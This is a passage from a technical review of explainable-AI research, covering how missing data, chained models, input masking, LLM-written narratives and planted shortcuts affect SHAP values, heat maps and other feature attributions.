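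They also found that the best imputation method depends on the goal. On the two datasets with few features and 70% of values missing at random, Soft Impute came closest to the true missing values, but the forest trained on the data it filled in was the least accurate, at 82%. A neural network was the worst at recovering the values but led to the highest accuracy, 90%. These datasets have only 150 flowers and 106 patients, and each figure averages five runs, so the order of the methods could easily change. Retraining forests on the complete data with new seeds would provide a noise floor here too, by showing how much the SHAP values move without any imputation.

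### Confidence intervals that ignore imputation

Filled-in values are guesses, so an analysis that treats them as observations will look more precise than it is. In *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, Golchian and Wright (2025) measured how this affects confidence intervals around feature importance. An interval's coverage is the share of repeated experiments in which it contains the true value, which should be 95% for a 95% interval.

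The researchers simulated datasets of 1,000 rows from known formulas and deleted 10%, 20% or 40% of the values in the affected features. Single imputation filled each missing value once, using either the average or missForest. Multiple imputation used MICE to create between 10 and 40 completed datasets with different guesses for the missing values. The researchers resampled each completed dataset, trained up to 20 models on the samples and calculated an interval for each feature's average absolute SHAP value. They repeated the procedure 1,000 times per setting. They used the average result over 10,000 datasets without missing values as the true value.

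Multiple imputation widens the interval when the completed datasets disagree. If $W$ is the average variance within each of $m$ completed datasets and $V$ is the variance of the results between them, the standard formula for the total variance is

$$T = W + \left(1 + \frac{1}{m}\right)V$$

Single imputation produces only one completed dataset, so it cannot estimate $V$ and in effect sets it to zero.

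With 40% missing data and XGBoost models, coverage for SHAP was well below the 95% target under single imputation, and it was especially low when averages were used to fill the gaps. In most settings, only multiple imputation came close to 95%. With 10% missing data, missForest did about as well as complete data. Single imputation also biased the importance estimates. In the simulations with a linear formula, filling in averages made important features look weaker, and missForest made them look stronger. Golchian and Wright suspect that missForest exaggerated importance because it used the outcome to fill in missing feature values.

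Intervals computed after multiple imputation sometimes had better coverage than those computed from the complete data. Golchian and Wright point out that this is partly luck. Resampling one dataset makes intervals too narrow and MICE makes them too wide. These errors offset each other in these simulations but may not do so elsewhere.

The same pattern appeared in data on 1,599 red wines, where the model predicts quality from chemical measurements. Golchian and Wright deleted 40% of the values and replaced them with averages. The importance of alcohol, the top feature, was then much lower than with the complete data, and the intervals were narrower, so the analysis looked more certain although it was less accurate. The order of the features stayed roughly the same. Multiple imputation gave wider intervals and a prediction error of 0.42, compared with 0.41 for the complete data and 0.48 for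 averages.

These intervals describe how important each feature is, on average, to the predictions of models trained on such data. A lender explaining one deployed model instead needs to know which value the pipeline inserted for a given applicant, and whether a different plausible value would have changed the explanation.

### Missing data, class imbalance and feature rankings

Missing values can also make feature rankings less stable when a developer retrains the model. Caraker and colleagues simulated two groups of five features, with a correlation of 0.9 within each group, and trained 30 models per setting. With complete data, 12 of the 20 within-group pairs of features had an unstable order. Deleting 10% of the values completely at random made all 20 unstable. Deleting 5% made 17 pairs unstable when the chance of a value being missing depended on other, observed values, and 18 when it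 depended on the missing value itself. With 20% missing, all 20 pairs were unstable under all three patterns of missing data.

A shortage of examples from one class had a similar effect. With a correlation of 0.8 and equal numbers of positive and negative examples, 7 of the 20 pairs were unstable. With one positive example for every three negatives, 19 were unstable, and at one in five or rarer, all 20 were. Positive examples are usually much rarer than that in data on fraud and rare diseases.

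The counts exaggerate the change somewhat. In the balanced data, the order of the least stable pair was already close to a coin toss, with 48% of model pairs disagreeing about it. Imbalance unsettled pairs whose order had been dependable. It may also take little disagreement for a pair to count as unstable. These simulations report the share of model pairs that disagree, and if the paper's usual 10% threshold applies to that share, two models out of 30 with the opposite order are enough.

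Caraker and colleagues attribute both results to having less information, which allows more models to predict equally well while using the features differently. If they are right, the number of rare examples may matter more than the ratio. A bank with 50,000 cases of fraud among a million transactions has the same imbalance as one with 50 cases among a thousand, but it has far more data for determining which of two features ranks higher.

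## Experiments on chains of models and on masked inputs

A data preparation step can itself be a model. A lender might use one model to read an applicant's income off a scanned payslip and a second model to compute a score from that income. If the lender runs SHAP only on the second model, the first model's mistakes pass into the explanation unnoticed.

Suppose the score is $2 \cdot \text{income} - \text{debt}$, with amounts in thousands and baselines of 50 for income and 30 for debt. An applicant earns 60 and owes 30, but the document reader drops the last zero of the income and passes on 6.

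| | Correct reading | Misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Income used by the scoring model | 60 | 6 |
| Score (the baseline score is 70) | 90 | −18 |
| Attribution of income | +20 | −88 |
| Attribution of debt | 0 | 0 |

The attribution of −88 is faithful to the scoring model, since $2 \times (6 - 50) = -88$. It also satisfies completeness, because 70 minus 88 is −18, and it is the same on every run. But it is false about the applicant, whose income should have raised the score. The completeness check that exposes a lender who groups ages only for the explanation can't detect this error, because the score and the explanation use the same wrong income. Printing the input next to its attribution helps, because an applicant who reads "income: 6,000" can object to the figure but may well believe an explanation that says only "income too low".

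Misreadings can also distort the explanations for applicants whose payslips the reader read correctly. Suppose the same reader processed the background data and dropped the last zero from one income in ten, lowering the average income from 50 to 45.5. An applicant with a correctly read income of 60 then gets an attribution of $2 \times (60 - 45.5) = 29$ instead of 20.

### Passing credit back through a chain

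One remedy is to explain the whole chain at once. Kernel SHAP and LIME can do this, but they have to run every model in the chain many times. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2022) proposed a faster method, G-DeepSHAP. It explains each model separately, with a technique suited to its type (linear, tree or neural network), and joins the results with a "generalized rescale rule".

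In one example chain, the first model computes $z = x_1 + x_2$ and the second computes $y = z^3$. The input is $(1, 3)$ and the baseline is $(0, 0)$.

1. Run the chain on both. $z$ goes from 0 to 4, and $y$ from 0 to 64.
2. Explain the second model. $z$ is its only input, so $z$ gets all 64.
3. Divide that by the change in $z$. Each unit of $z$ is worth $64/4 = 16$.
4. Explain the first model. $x_1$ contributed 1 to $z$, and $x_2$ contributed 3.
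5. Multiply. $x_1$ gets $1 \times 16 = 16$, and $x_2$ gets $3 \times 16 = 48$.

The first model may have several outputs $z_j$. If $\phi_{ij}$ is the attribution of feature $i$ for output $z_j$, and $\psi_j$ is the attribution of $z_j$ in the second model, the rule is

$$\phi_i = \sum_j \phi_{ij}\,\frac{\psi_j}{z_j(x) - z_j(x')}$$

For longer chains, the step repeats backwards through the chain. The result satisfies completeness because, for each $j$, the $\phi_{ij}$ add up to $z_j(x) - z_j(x')$, which cancels the denominator.

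The exact Shapley values are slightly different, at 19 for $x_1$ and 45 for $x_2$. They are averages over the two orders in which the inputs can change. If $x_1$ changes first, it raises $y$ from 0 to 1, and $x_2$ then raises it to 64. If $x_2$ changes first, it raises $y$ to 27, and $x_1$ adds the remaining 37. The rule gives 16 and 48 because it gives every unit of $z$ equal credit, although the cube makes later units add more to $y$ than earlier ones. In a chain of linear models, every unit adds the same amount, and an earlier version of the paper, *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021), proves that the rule is then exact.

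The error can be much larger when contributions cancel. At the input $(1, -1)$, $z$ is 0, as at the baseline. Step 3 would divide zero by zero, and the method sets the result to zero, so neither feature gets credit, although the exact values are +1 and −1. A near-cancellation has almost the same effect in this example. At $(1, -0.9)$, the rule gives 0.010 and −0.009, while the exact values are 0.865 and −0.864. Completeness holds in both cases, so checking it does not reveal the problem.

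Attributions also depend on how a computation is divided into models. A program that computes $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ in one step makes the same predictions as the chain, but an exact explainer would give it attributions of 19 and 45. Chen, Lundberg and Lee acknowledge that their method does not guarantee equal attributions for models that compute the same function.

They apply the rule to one baseline at a time and average the attributions. An older version, DeepSHAP, averaged the baselines first, which is equivalent only for linear models. For $y = x^2$ at $x = 2$, baselines of −1 and 1 both give an attribution of 3, but their average, 0, gives 4. In their checks, attributions were consistent with 1,000 baselines. This agrees with the finding that SHAP's top three features still vary a good deal with 100 background rows, although their own loan experiment used 100.

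### Genes, mortality and loans

In the biological experiment, Chen, Lundberg and Lee explained two models that use gene activity, one to predict Alzheimer's disease and the other to predict the stage of a breast tumour. A list of attributions for thousands of individual genes is hard to use, so they added up the attributions by biological pathway. A gene that belongs to two pathways would count twice, so they used a second rescaling step to shrink the totals until they matched the prediction again.

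They then searched the medical literature for the top genes and pathways and found support for many of them. This is weak evidence, because the literature is so large that it links a great many genes to some disease. For the two Alzheimer's genes they single out, the supporting studies are about prion diseases and another form of dementia. The studies they cite for the pathways are more relevant. As they point out, this kind of check also tests the model and the explainer together, so it can't show that the explainer alone is right.

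The health experiment resembles the payslip problem more closely. The researchers trained a model to predict death on American health surveys from 1999 to 2008 and tested it on surveys from 2009 to 2014. They planted a fault by recording body weight in pounds instead of kilograms in two of the three test rounds. Then they added the model's loss, a measure of how wrong each prediction is, as a final function in the chain and asked which features raised the loss.

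Among people who had died, weight clearly raised the loss in the two faulty rounds. Attributions for the prediction had the same general shape as in training, so an analyst who did not compare the survey rounds could easily have missed the fault. But the loss attributions did not reveal it among survivors. The model associated higher weight with a lower risk of death, so the inflated weights only made its correct predictions more confident. Loss attributions also require known outcomes. A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so it could not use the loss to find the misread payslip.

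The finance experiment divided the 22 features in a dataset of home-equity credit applications among three models. A "fraud score" used three features about when the applicant had opened accounts, and a "credit score" used nine about payment history. A bank model combined the two scores with the ten remaining features. Explaining only the bank model showed that the fraud and credit scores mattered a lot, which tells an applicant little. G-DeepSHAP traced most of the fraud score's influence to the age of the applicant's oldest account, and showed that the credit score relied on the time since the last late payment.

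Surprisingly, a low number of months since the last late payment counted in the applicant's favour. A likely reason is that the dataset uses a negative code, which counts as a low number, for people with no late payments on record. If so, the attribution is faithful to the chain, but a reader who does not know the code would wrongly conclude that a recent late payment helped the applicant.

This pipeline is simpler than a real one because all three models learned to predict repayment risk. A real fraud score predicts fraud, and the bank model might use it in a less regular way.

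Chen, Lundberg and Lee compared methods by replacing the top five features with baseline values and measuring how much the prediction changed. On the loans, G-DeepSHAP did much better than LIME. It was competitive with Kernel SHAP and IME, another sampling method for Shapley values, and was several orders of magnitude faster than either. In a chain that recognises handwritten zeros, it beat Kernel SHAP and LIME and roughly matched IME. These tests show that the top features matter to the chain, but they do not measure how close the attributions are to exact Shapley values. An explainer that gives 16 and 48 instead of 19 and 45 would do just as well, because the order is the same.

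Tracing a prediction back to only the original features can also hide useful information. In the earlier version of the paper, a boosted-tree model combined the risk estimates of five neural networks into one prediction of death. A high estimate from one of the two most accurate networks lowered the combined prediction. An engineer would want to know this, but it appears only in the attributions for the five networks, not in those for original features such as age or blood pressure.

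### Models that belong to different companies

Kernel SHAP cannot explain a chain if nobody has access to all of it, and credit scores usually come from companies that keep their models secret. The rescale rule still works in this case because each company needs to run only its own model. Suppose an applicant's credit score is 20 points below the baseline and the bank's explainer attributes −30 to it, or 1.5 per point. The bank sends the −30 to the scoring company, whose own explainer attributes 15 of the 20 points to late payments. The company reports that late payments account for $-15 \times 1.5 = -22.5$, and the bank passes this on to the applicant.

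The companies have to cooperate and use the same baselines. The bank must also trust the scoring company's figures, because it can check that they add up to −30 but not that the company has divided the 30 points correctly. The applicant benefits because they can dispute a late payment that never happened, which they couldn't do if told only that their credit score was low.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee recommend G-DeepSHAP mainly for debugging and for finding scientific leads. For high-stakes decisions they prefer exact methods or models simple enough to need no explainer, but they accept that neither is feasible when different companies own parts of the chain. Lending is a high-stakes use and also their main example of such a chain, so loan applicants may have to rely on G-DeepSHAP's approximate explanations.

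Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* that most explanation methods overlook the decisions made before a prediction. They propose explaining the data, the analysis set-up, the learning process and the model's quality as well as its output, and they wrote 112 questions that such explanations should answer. Asking where the income figure came from would have exposed the misread payslip more directly than any attribution.

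### When the model reacts to the mask

An explanation can also be wrong when there is only one model, because masked inputs often fall outside the model's training distribution. The mask itself may then lower the model's score, and the explainer attributes that drop to whatever the mask covered.

Suppose a model divides a brain scan into 16 patches, one of which contains a tumour. Its tumour score is 0.6 if that patch is visible and 0 if not, minus 0.1 for every black patch. SHAP with a black baseline gives 0.7 to the tumour patch and 0.1 to each of the other 15, which together get 1.5 of the total of 2.2, or 68% of the credit. These values are correct for the function, since black patches do lower the score. But the hospital's scans contain no black patches, and a doctor would wrongly conclude that the model relies on healthy tissue all over the brain.

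Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named this effect in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They blacked out small squares in ordinary photographs and ran ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the masked images. Its predictions shifted towards classes such as "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton", which resemble a picture full of black squares. The predicted class often changed even when they blacked out the least relevant squares first. With a quarter of the picture masked, the predictions were largely unrelated to what was still visible.

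They also ran LIME with eight mask colours and compared the top-ranked regions for every pair of colours. The ResNet-50 explanations agreed hardly more than random ones would. A vision transformer processes an image as a set of separate patches, so it can skip the missing ones. This kept its predictions sensible with large parts of the image missing. It also made the LIME explanations identical for all colours, but only because the masks no longer had a colour. Training ResNet-50 on images with half their patches blacked out reduced the problem too, but retraining produces a different network from the one that needed explaining.

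Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measured the effect on eight medical datasets. They used a vision transformer for images, the language model Llama 3.1 8B for exam questions and XGBoost for tables. They masked different shares of each input, replacing image patches with black, words with a placeholder and numbers with the feature's average. On brain scans, masking pushed the predictions towards "healthy", even when the tumour was still visible and when they left the central patches unmasked.

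Their measure of bias compares how often the model predicts each class $c$ on masked inputs, $Q(c)$, with how often it does so on complete inputs, $P(c)$:

$$\sum_c Q(c)\,\log\frac{Q(c)}{P(c)}$$

The result is 0 if the proportions stay the same. If a model classifies half of the complete scans and three quarters of the masked scans as healthy, the result is 0.13.

They tested several remedies. One used whatever ability the model has to skip missing parts, and another retrained the model on masked inputs. Their own remedy, MCal, leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its output scores $s$ with a linear formula, $Ws + b$, which has only 20 parameters for four classes. They choose the parameters so that the adjusted prediction for a masked input matches the model's prediction for the complete input, and they fit a separate formula for each fraction of the input masked.

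| Dataset | No correction | Skipping missing parts | Retraining | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.140 | 0.0007 | 0.0074 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.150 | 0.027 | 0.0088 |
| Breast tissue images | 0.187 | 0.154 | 0.022 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA exam questions | 0.161 | 0.027 | 0.170 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA exam questions | 0.189 | 0.140 | 0.152 | 0.0090 |
| PhysioNet patient records | 0.117 | 0.081 | 0.0056 | 0.0050 |
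| Breast cancer measurements | 0.102 | 0.213 | 0.0057 | 0.00002 |
| Fetal heart monitoring | 0.106 | 0.285 | 0.0066 | 0.0034 |

MCal reduced the bias by a factor of more than 15 on every dataset, and retraining did better only on the brain scans. The comparison favours MCal somewhat, because it used a separate formula for each proportion of masked input, while a single retrained model had to handle them all. With only one formula, MCal usually did worse than retraining. Skipping missing values made XGBoost more biased on two of the three tables, probably because its trees were trained on complete data and had no examples from which to learn which branch a missing value should take.

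Skipping patches hardly helped on the medical images, although it had worked very well for Jain and colleagues. One explanation is that the measure also counts reasonable predictions as bias. If the mask hides the tumour, "healthy" is a sensible prediction for what remains, and even an ideal model will make it more often on masked scans. In contrast, "crossword puzzle" is not a sensible prediction for a masked photograph of a dog. The scans with the tumour still visible show that the bias is real, but some of the 0.118 is probably not bias.

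The measure can also be too lenient. A correction that ignored the image and assigned classes at random in the right proportions would score a perfect 0. MCal is better than such a correction, since it generally improved accuracy on masked inputs. Sridhar and colleagues also report that on the brain scans, the top features in LIME and SHAP explanations preserved more of the model's confidence on their own after the correction. But they had fitted MCal to make masked inputs produce the original prediction, so an improvement on that test was expected.

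### Which model the corrected explanation describes

If the hospital keeps using the original model for its diagnoses, an explanation of the corrected model describes a model the hospital doesn't use. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, therefore require a correction to leave the order of the classes unchanged. Their method, ReCalX, divides the output scores by a number called a temperature before converting them into probabilities. A higher temperature makes the model less confident without changing the order of the classes. The temperature depends on how much of the input the explainer has masked.

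ReCalX aims to calibrate models, so that, for example, 90% of the predictions a model makes with 90% confidence are correct. Masking made calibration much worse in the image classifiers tested. With black masks, the worst calibration error for ResNet-50 was 0.418, and ReCalX reduced it to 0.013. Ordinary temperature scaling, fitted only to complete images, reduced the ResNet-50 error to 0.181 but raised a vision transformer's error from 0.262 to 0.306.

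ReCalX and MCal solve different problems. Temperature scaling never changes the top class, so it cannot correct a drift towards "healthy". In Sridhar and colleagues' experiments, ordinary temperature scaling left the bias within about 3% of its original value on seven of the eight datasets. On the eighth, the bias quadrupled, which should be impossible, so the figures probably contain an error.

Better calibration improved the explanations more modestly. On a dataset about electricity prices, Decker and colleagues removed the three features that SHAP ranked highest and retrained the model. The loss rose by 33% with the ranking from the recalibrated model and by 24% with the original ranking. This shows that the new ranking is better at finding features that are useful for the task, though these aren't necessarily the features the original model used. Recalibration also made explanations of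 image classifiers less sensitive to small changes in the input. For Kernel SHAP with black masks, the average sensitivity fell from 1.43 to 1.36 for ResNet-50 and from 1.47 to 1.13 for DenseNet121.

They also prove a limit on how far miscalibration can move an individual explanation, but it is too loose to be informative. At 95% confidence, the limit on the average squared error is 4.9 plus a term for the calibration error. SHAP values for a probability lie between −1 and 1, so their squared error cannot exceed 4. The evidence for recalibration therefore comes from the experiments.

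### Language models that put the scores into words

Few loan applicants know how to interpret a SHAP value of +0.135, so some developers add a language model to the end of the chain to turn the scores into a readable paragraph. The paragraph can be wrong even when the SHAP values are right.

He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, sort the mistakes into three types. A rank error puts the features in the wrong order of importance, a sign error reverses the direction of an effect, and a value error misstates the input. One paragraph about a school student contained all three. It swapped the importance of going out and past failures, reversed the effect of weekend drinking, and gave the student's score for going out as 5 instead of 4.

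They built a system that catches such mistakes. One language model writes a paragraph about the four most important features, and a second model extracts each feature's rank, sign and value from that paragraph. A simple program compares these with the SHAP table and sends any errors back for a rewrite. They tested this with five language models on five datasets. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the simplest design, reduced the number of paragraphs with errors by 90% after three rounds.

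The check's extraction step can itself make mistakes, and a paragraph can apparently avoid a value error by leaving the value out. That omission would matter in the payslip example, where "your income of 6,000" is the only clue that something has gone wrong. The comparison also ignores any reasons the writer adds, such as "a long loan suggests poor planning", which a SHAP table neither supports nor contradicts.

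In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) studied whether such errors affect some groups more than others. They took 100 people with unfavourable predictions from each of four datasets, on loans, promotions, school performance and law school admission. Five language models explained each prediction from the person's details and the three largest SHAP values. The predictive models did not use attributes such as sex, age or race. In one condition the researchers gave the language model these attributes, in another they withheld them, and in a third they changed one attribute and kept everything else the same.

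Explanations differed significantly between groups in all four datasets and for all five language models. Some groups got more false statements because they more often had feature values that prompted the language models to write plausible but untrue things. This happened even when the attributes were withheld, but not with a more accurate language model. Disclosing the attributes also led to less complete or more negative explanations for groups that have historically faced discrimination or that stereotypes associate with worse outcomes. Withholding the attributes mostly solved this second problem.

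Their prompts also combine two comparisons. SHAP values compare an applicant with the explainer's baseline, but the prompts supply averages only for accepted applicants. One resulting paragraph described an applicant's 48-month loan as much longer than the average of about 18 months among approved applicants. This comparison is easy to understand, but the SHAP value beside it may measure the difference from another group.

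Paragraphs can do well on other measures without being accurate. *NEURON* (2026), a system that writes clinical explanations from SHAP values and retrieved documents, scored 0.81 on criteria meant to reflect human needs, compared with 0.56 for the SHAP values alone. Over 30 runs, its paragraphs covered features that carried 94% of the total SHAP attribution, and they mentioned nearly the same features every time. But a paragraph can mention the right feature and reverse its effect, and neither coverage nor consistency in the features mentioned would detect that error.

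The rescale rule cannot carry credit back through a system that retrieves documents and writes an answer from them, because Step 3 divides by the change in an intermediate number, and here the intermediate result is a set of documents. A small change to the question may leave that set unchanged or replace a document. An explainer can still delete words or documents and rerun the whole system, but each deletion creates another masked input, and a model that samples its answers randomly adds further noise.

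## Experiments with known faults in the model or data

Engineers often use explanations to look for faults that don't show up in accuracy figures. If a hospital stamps a tag on the X-rays of its sickest patients, a model can learn to recognise the tag instead of the disease. It will still do well in testing, because the test images are tagged the same way. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that audits with explanation methods have repeatedly exposed such shortcuts in accurate models. In a well-known case from 2019, a heat map for a classifier of horses and cars highlighted a photographer's watermark, which turned out to be more common in one class than in the other.

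Successes like this don't show how many faults the heat maps missed. Researchers test for this by planting a fault, confirming that the model has picked it up, and checking whether explanations reveal it. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows that complete and linear methods aren't guaranteed to succeed, but trained models could be easier to explain than the worst case.

### Faults in the data, the model and the input

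Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted faults in data and models for *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020). They gave the training data a shortcut or wrong labels, reset a trained model's weights to random values, as a programming error might, and tested models on images unlike their training data. They compared 15 ways of making heat maps, including the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP. Several of the 15, such as Guided Backpropagation, change the rules for passing signals backwards through the network.

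They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs, the model's predictions and heat maps (gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients), and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

| Planted fault | Heat maps | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut in the background | Most methods highlighted the background | Unsure: median ratings of 2, 2 and 3, against 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model |
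| Wrong labels in the training data | Looked much the same as with correct labels | Rejected the model because of its predictions |
| Weights reset to random values | Guided Backpropagation and similar methods hardly reacted to changes in the later layers | Rejected the model because of its predictions |
| Images unlike the training data | Looked similar to maps from a suitable model | Rejected the model because of its predictions |

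To create the shortcut, the researchers put every bird in front of sky and every dog in front of bamboo. The network then told empty pictures of sky and bamboo apart with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds. The heat maps from 13 of the 15 methods had a structural similarity of 0.44 to 0.70 with an ideal map that attributes the prediction entirely to the background. Every method scored at least 0.78 on a more lenient comparison, but the standard for that comparison included the method's own map of the empty background, so the score partly measured how similar a method's maps were to each other.

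The result for wrong labels is weaker evidence against heat maps than it seems. The network reached 93.2% accuracy on training data in which 10% of the labels were wrong. If accuracy was measured against the labels as given, including the wrong ones, the network may have learned only about a third of the wrong labels. For the other mislabelled images, it would still predict the correct class for the usual reasons, so a faithful heat map should not change. Methods that rank training examples by their influence on the model are better suited to finding wrong labels. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes an experiment by Koh and Liang in which such a ranking helped to uncover flipped labels.

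Judging heat maps by eye can be misleading when the images are unlike a model's training data. When a network trained on handwritten digits received pictures of clothing, its gradient maps had a structural similarity of 0.70 with those of a network trained on clothing, but the correlation between the two networks' rankings of the pixels was only 0.001.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify defective models from heat maps. This is slightly too strong for the shortcut, since the median rating fell from 4 to 2 with gradient and SmoothGrad maps, and most participants noted that the maps did not highlight what they expected. But some still recommended the model. For the other faults, participants hardly needed heat maps, because anyone who knows dogs can see that a breed label is wrong. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might rely more on heat maps in a field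 they know nothing about.

### Signals the user does not know about

In the bird and dog experiment, the researchers knew to look at the background. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, imagine an engineer who is given a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays and is not told that it relies on a hospital tag.

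The experiments used knee X-rays, hand X-rays (for estimating bone age) and photographs of dogs. The researchers marked the training images of one class with a text tag, stripes or a blurred background. They then added the same signal to images that the model had assigned to other classes. If this switched the prediction to the marked class more than 85% of the time, they counted the model as faulty. They counted a model as normal only if its predictions switched less than 10% of the time for each of the three signals.

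One of their measures compares the faulty model's heat map of a tagged image with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. Another makes the same comparison for a normal model, which ignores the tag and so ought to score much lower. These are the average structural similarities:

| Images | Gradient: faulty / normal | Integrated Gradients: faulty / normal | Guided Backpropagation: faulty / normal |
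|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.81 / 0.61 |
| Knees | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.76 / 0.63 |
| Dogs | 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.79 / 0.77 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The heat maps highlight the tag whether or not the model relies on it. On the dog photographs, the gradient map resembled the ideal map more closely for the model that ignored the tag than for the model that relied on it. A bright tag therefore gives an engineer a reason to test the model, but doesn't show that anything is wrong. No method reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone who knew to look for it.

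The engineer's main problem is that she may have no tagged images to look at. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognise sheep by a patch added to the training images and mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A Grad-CAM map of a misclassified sheep cannot highlight the patch, because the image does not contain it.

For this situation, Adebayo and colleagues compared the heat maps of faulty and normal models on images without the signal. High similarity would mean that the maps give no warning. For the tag, similarity was 0.64 to 0.75 with Guided Backpropagation but only 0.32 to 0.42 with the other three methods, which is mostly weak by the paper's guide. They nevertheless conclude that the methods do not reveal unknown signals. The numbers are not enough to confirm or refute this, because there is no figure for how similar the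 maps of two normal models would be. Retraining with a different random seed also changes heat maps, so a similarity of 0.37 could reflect the fault or only the change of seed.

A study with 200 people gives more direct evidence. Some participants knew about the possible signals and others did not. Besides SmoothGrad, it tested influence functions, which rank the training images, and TCAV. TCAV users supply examples of a concept, such as the tag, and the method measures how much the prediction depends on it. These are the median ratings, again from 1 to 5:

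| Explanation | Not warned: normal model | Not warned: faulty model | Warned: normal model | Warned: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the participants who had a warning and used TCAV rejected the faulty model. SmoothGrad and TCAV also helped participants without a warning somewhat, lowering their rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3. But a rating of 3 means the participant is undecided, and a company could easily release a model on that basis.

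### Reading heat maps with a classifier

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues reply in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the measures of Adebayo and colleagues are hard to interpret because no score marks the point at which an explanation contains no information. The measures also use different units for different kinds of explanation, so they can't show whether a heat map is better at finding a fault than a list of influential training images. When Cardozo and colleagues applied the measures to explanations made of pure noise, the scores fell but did not show that the explanations were worthless.

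Their alternative is to replace the human reader with a classifier. They train 100 models that rely on a planted signal and 100 that do not. The classifier learns from the explanations of 70 models of each kind and then has to say, for explanations of the remaining 60, whether the model is faulty. Its accuracy is the score, and 0.5 is what guessing would achieve. The idea comes from information theory. If $P_1$ and $P_0$ are the distributions of explanations from faulty and normal models, the lowest average loss that any classifier can reach is

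$$1 - \mathrm{JS}(P_1, P_0)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measured in bits. It is 0 when faulty and normal models produce each explanation equally often, and 1 when they never produce the same explanation. Trained classifiers rarely reach the best possible loss, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

They tested Integrated Gradients, influential training examples and concept extraction on simple drawings of shapes. The signals were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image. Every method scored above 0.5 for every signal. On one of the two datasets, the classifier often identified faulty models from their heat maps with 100% accuracy. It could do so even with images that lacked the signal and belonged to unaffected classes, whose heat maps look normal to people. Concept extraction did worst, and noise was harder to detect than the square or the stripe.

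The two papers are compatible. Cardozo and colleagues show that the information is in the explanations, and the study with 200 people shows that users have trouble extracting it. It is less clear that the classifier detects *unknown* signals, as the title of Cardozo and colleagues' paper suggests. The classifier learned from 70 models with exactly the same fault, and the engineer with the knee X-rays doesn't have such models. If she knew enough to train them, she could more easily add the tag to a few images and see whether the predictions change.

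### Heat maps that follow whatever stands out

The horse watermark convinced many people that heat maps reveal what a model has learned. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and added a control that the original lacked. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In the second, it appeared on half of the pictures of each animal, so it carried no information about which animal was shown. The third version had no watermarks.

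The networks trained on the 80/20 version used the watermark. The chance that they gave a random dog picture a higher dog score than a random cat picture fell from 92% to 79% when the watermark stopped predicting the class. But all five attribution methods highlighted the watermark for every network. Pixels in the watermarked area typically received about twice the average attribution, whether or not the watermark had been informative in training. Across the 80/20 and half-and-half networks, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 61% to 70% of the variation in this ratio, while which version of the data the network was trained on explained 2% to 3%.

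The last figure may understate the difference, because the calculation appears to pool pictures with and without a watermark, and the watermark accounts for most of the variation. However, the two sets of results were hard to tell apart on a chart, except with one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, the method used to make the 2019 discovery.

These heat maps may still be faithful. A network may need the watermarked pixels to work out what lies underneath. The networks trained without watermarks also did worse when watermarks appeared, so the watermark did affect their output. An attribution can correctly identify a region that influenced the prediction and still be useless for deciding whether the network has learned a shortcut.

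Part of the effect also seems to come from the baseline. When Clark and colleagues inverted the colour scale so that 0 meant white, two methods gave the watermark less attribution than the same area without it, and Integrated Gradients usually did too. A baseline left at zero would change from black to white, as in the digit experiment by Kindermans and colleagues, and would then be closer to the bright watermark.

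### Tasks with a known correct answer

Even when researchers plant a shortcut, they never fully know what a trained network bases its predictions on. Some therefore test explanation methods on formulas, for which they can calculate the correct attributions.

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, generated 2,000 formulas that are sums of separate effects. For example, at $(2, 3, 4)$, the formula $F = x_1 + x_2x_3$ has the effects $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2x_3 = 12$. An explainer returns one number $\phi_i$ per feature, so the test compares $\phi_1$ with 2 and $\phi_2 + \phi_3$ with 12, after converting each explainer's numbers to the same scale.

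SHAP came closest to the correct answers. Every method got worse with more features, more interactions and more features per interaction. LIME failed to produce explanations for many of the larger formulas, which left the simpler ones and made it appear to improve with more features. On models trained with three real tabular datasets, SHAP's error was at most 0.003 and LIME's ranged from 0.06 to 0.95, where 0 means the attributions are in the right proportions.

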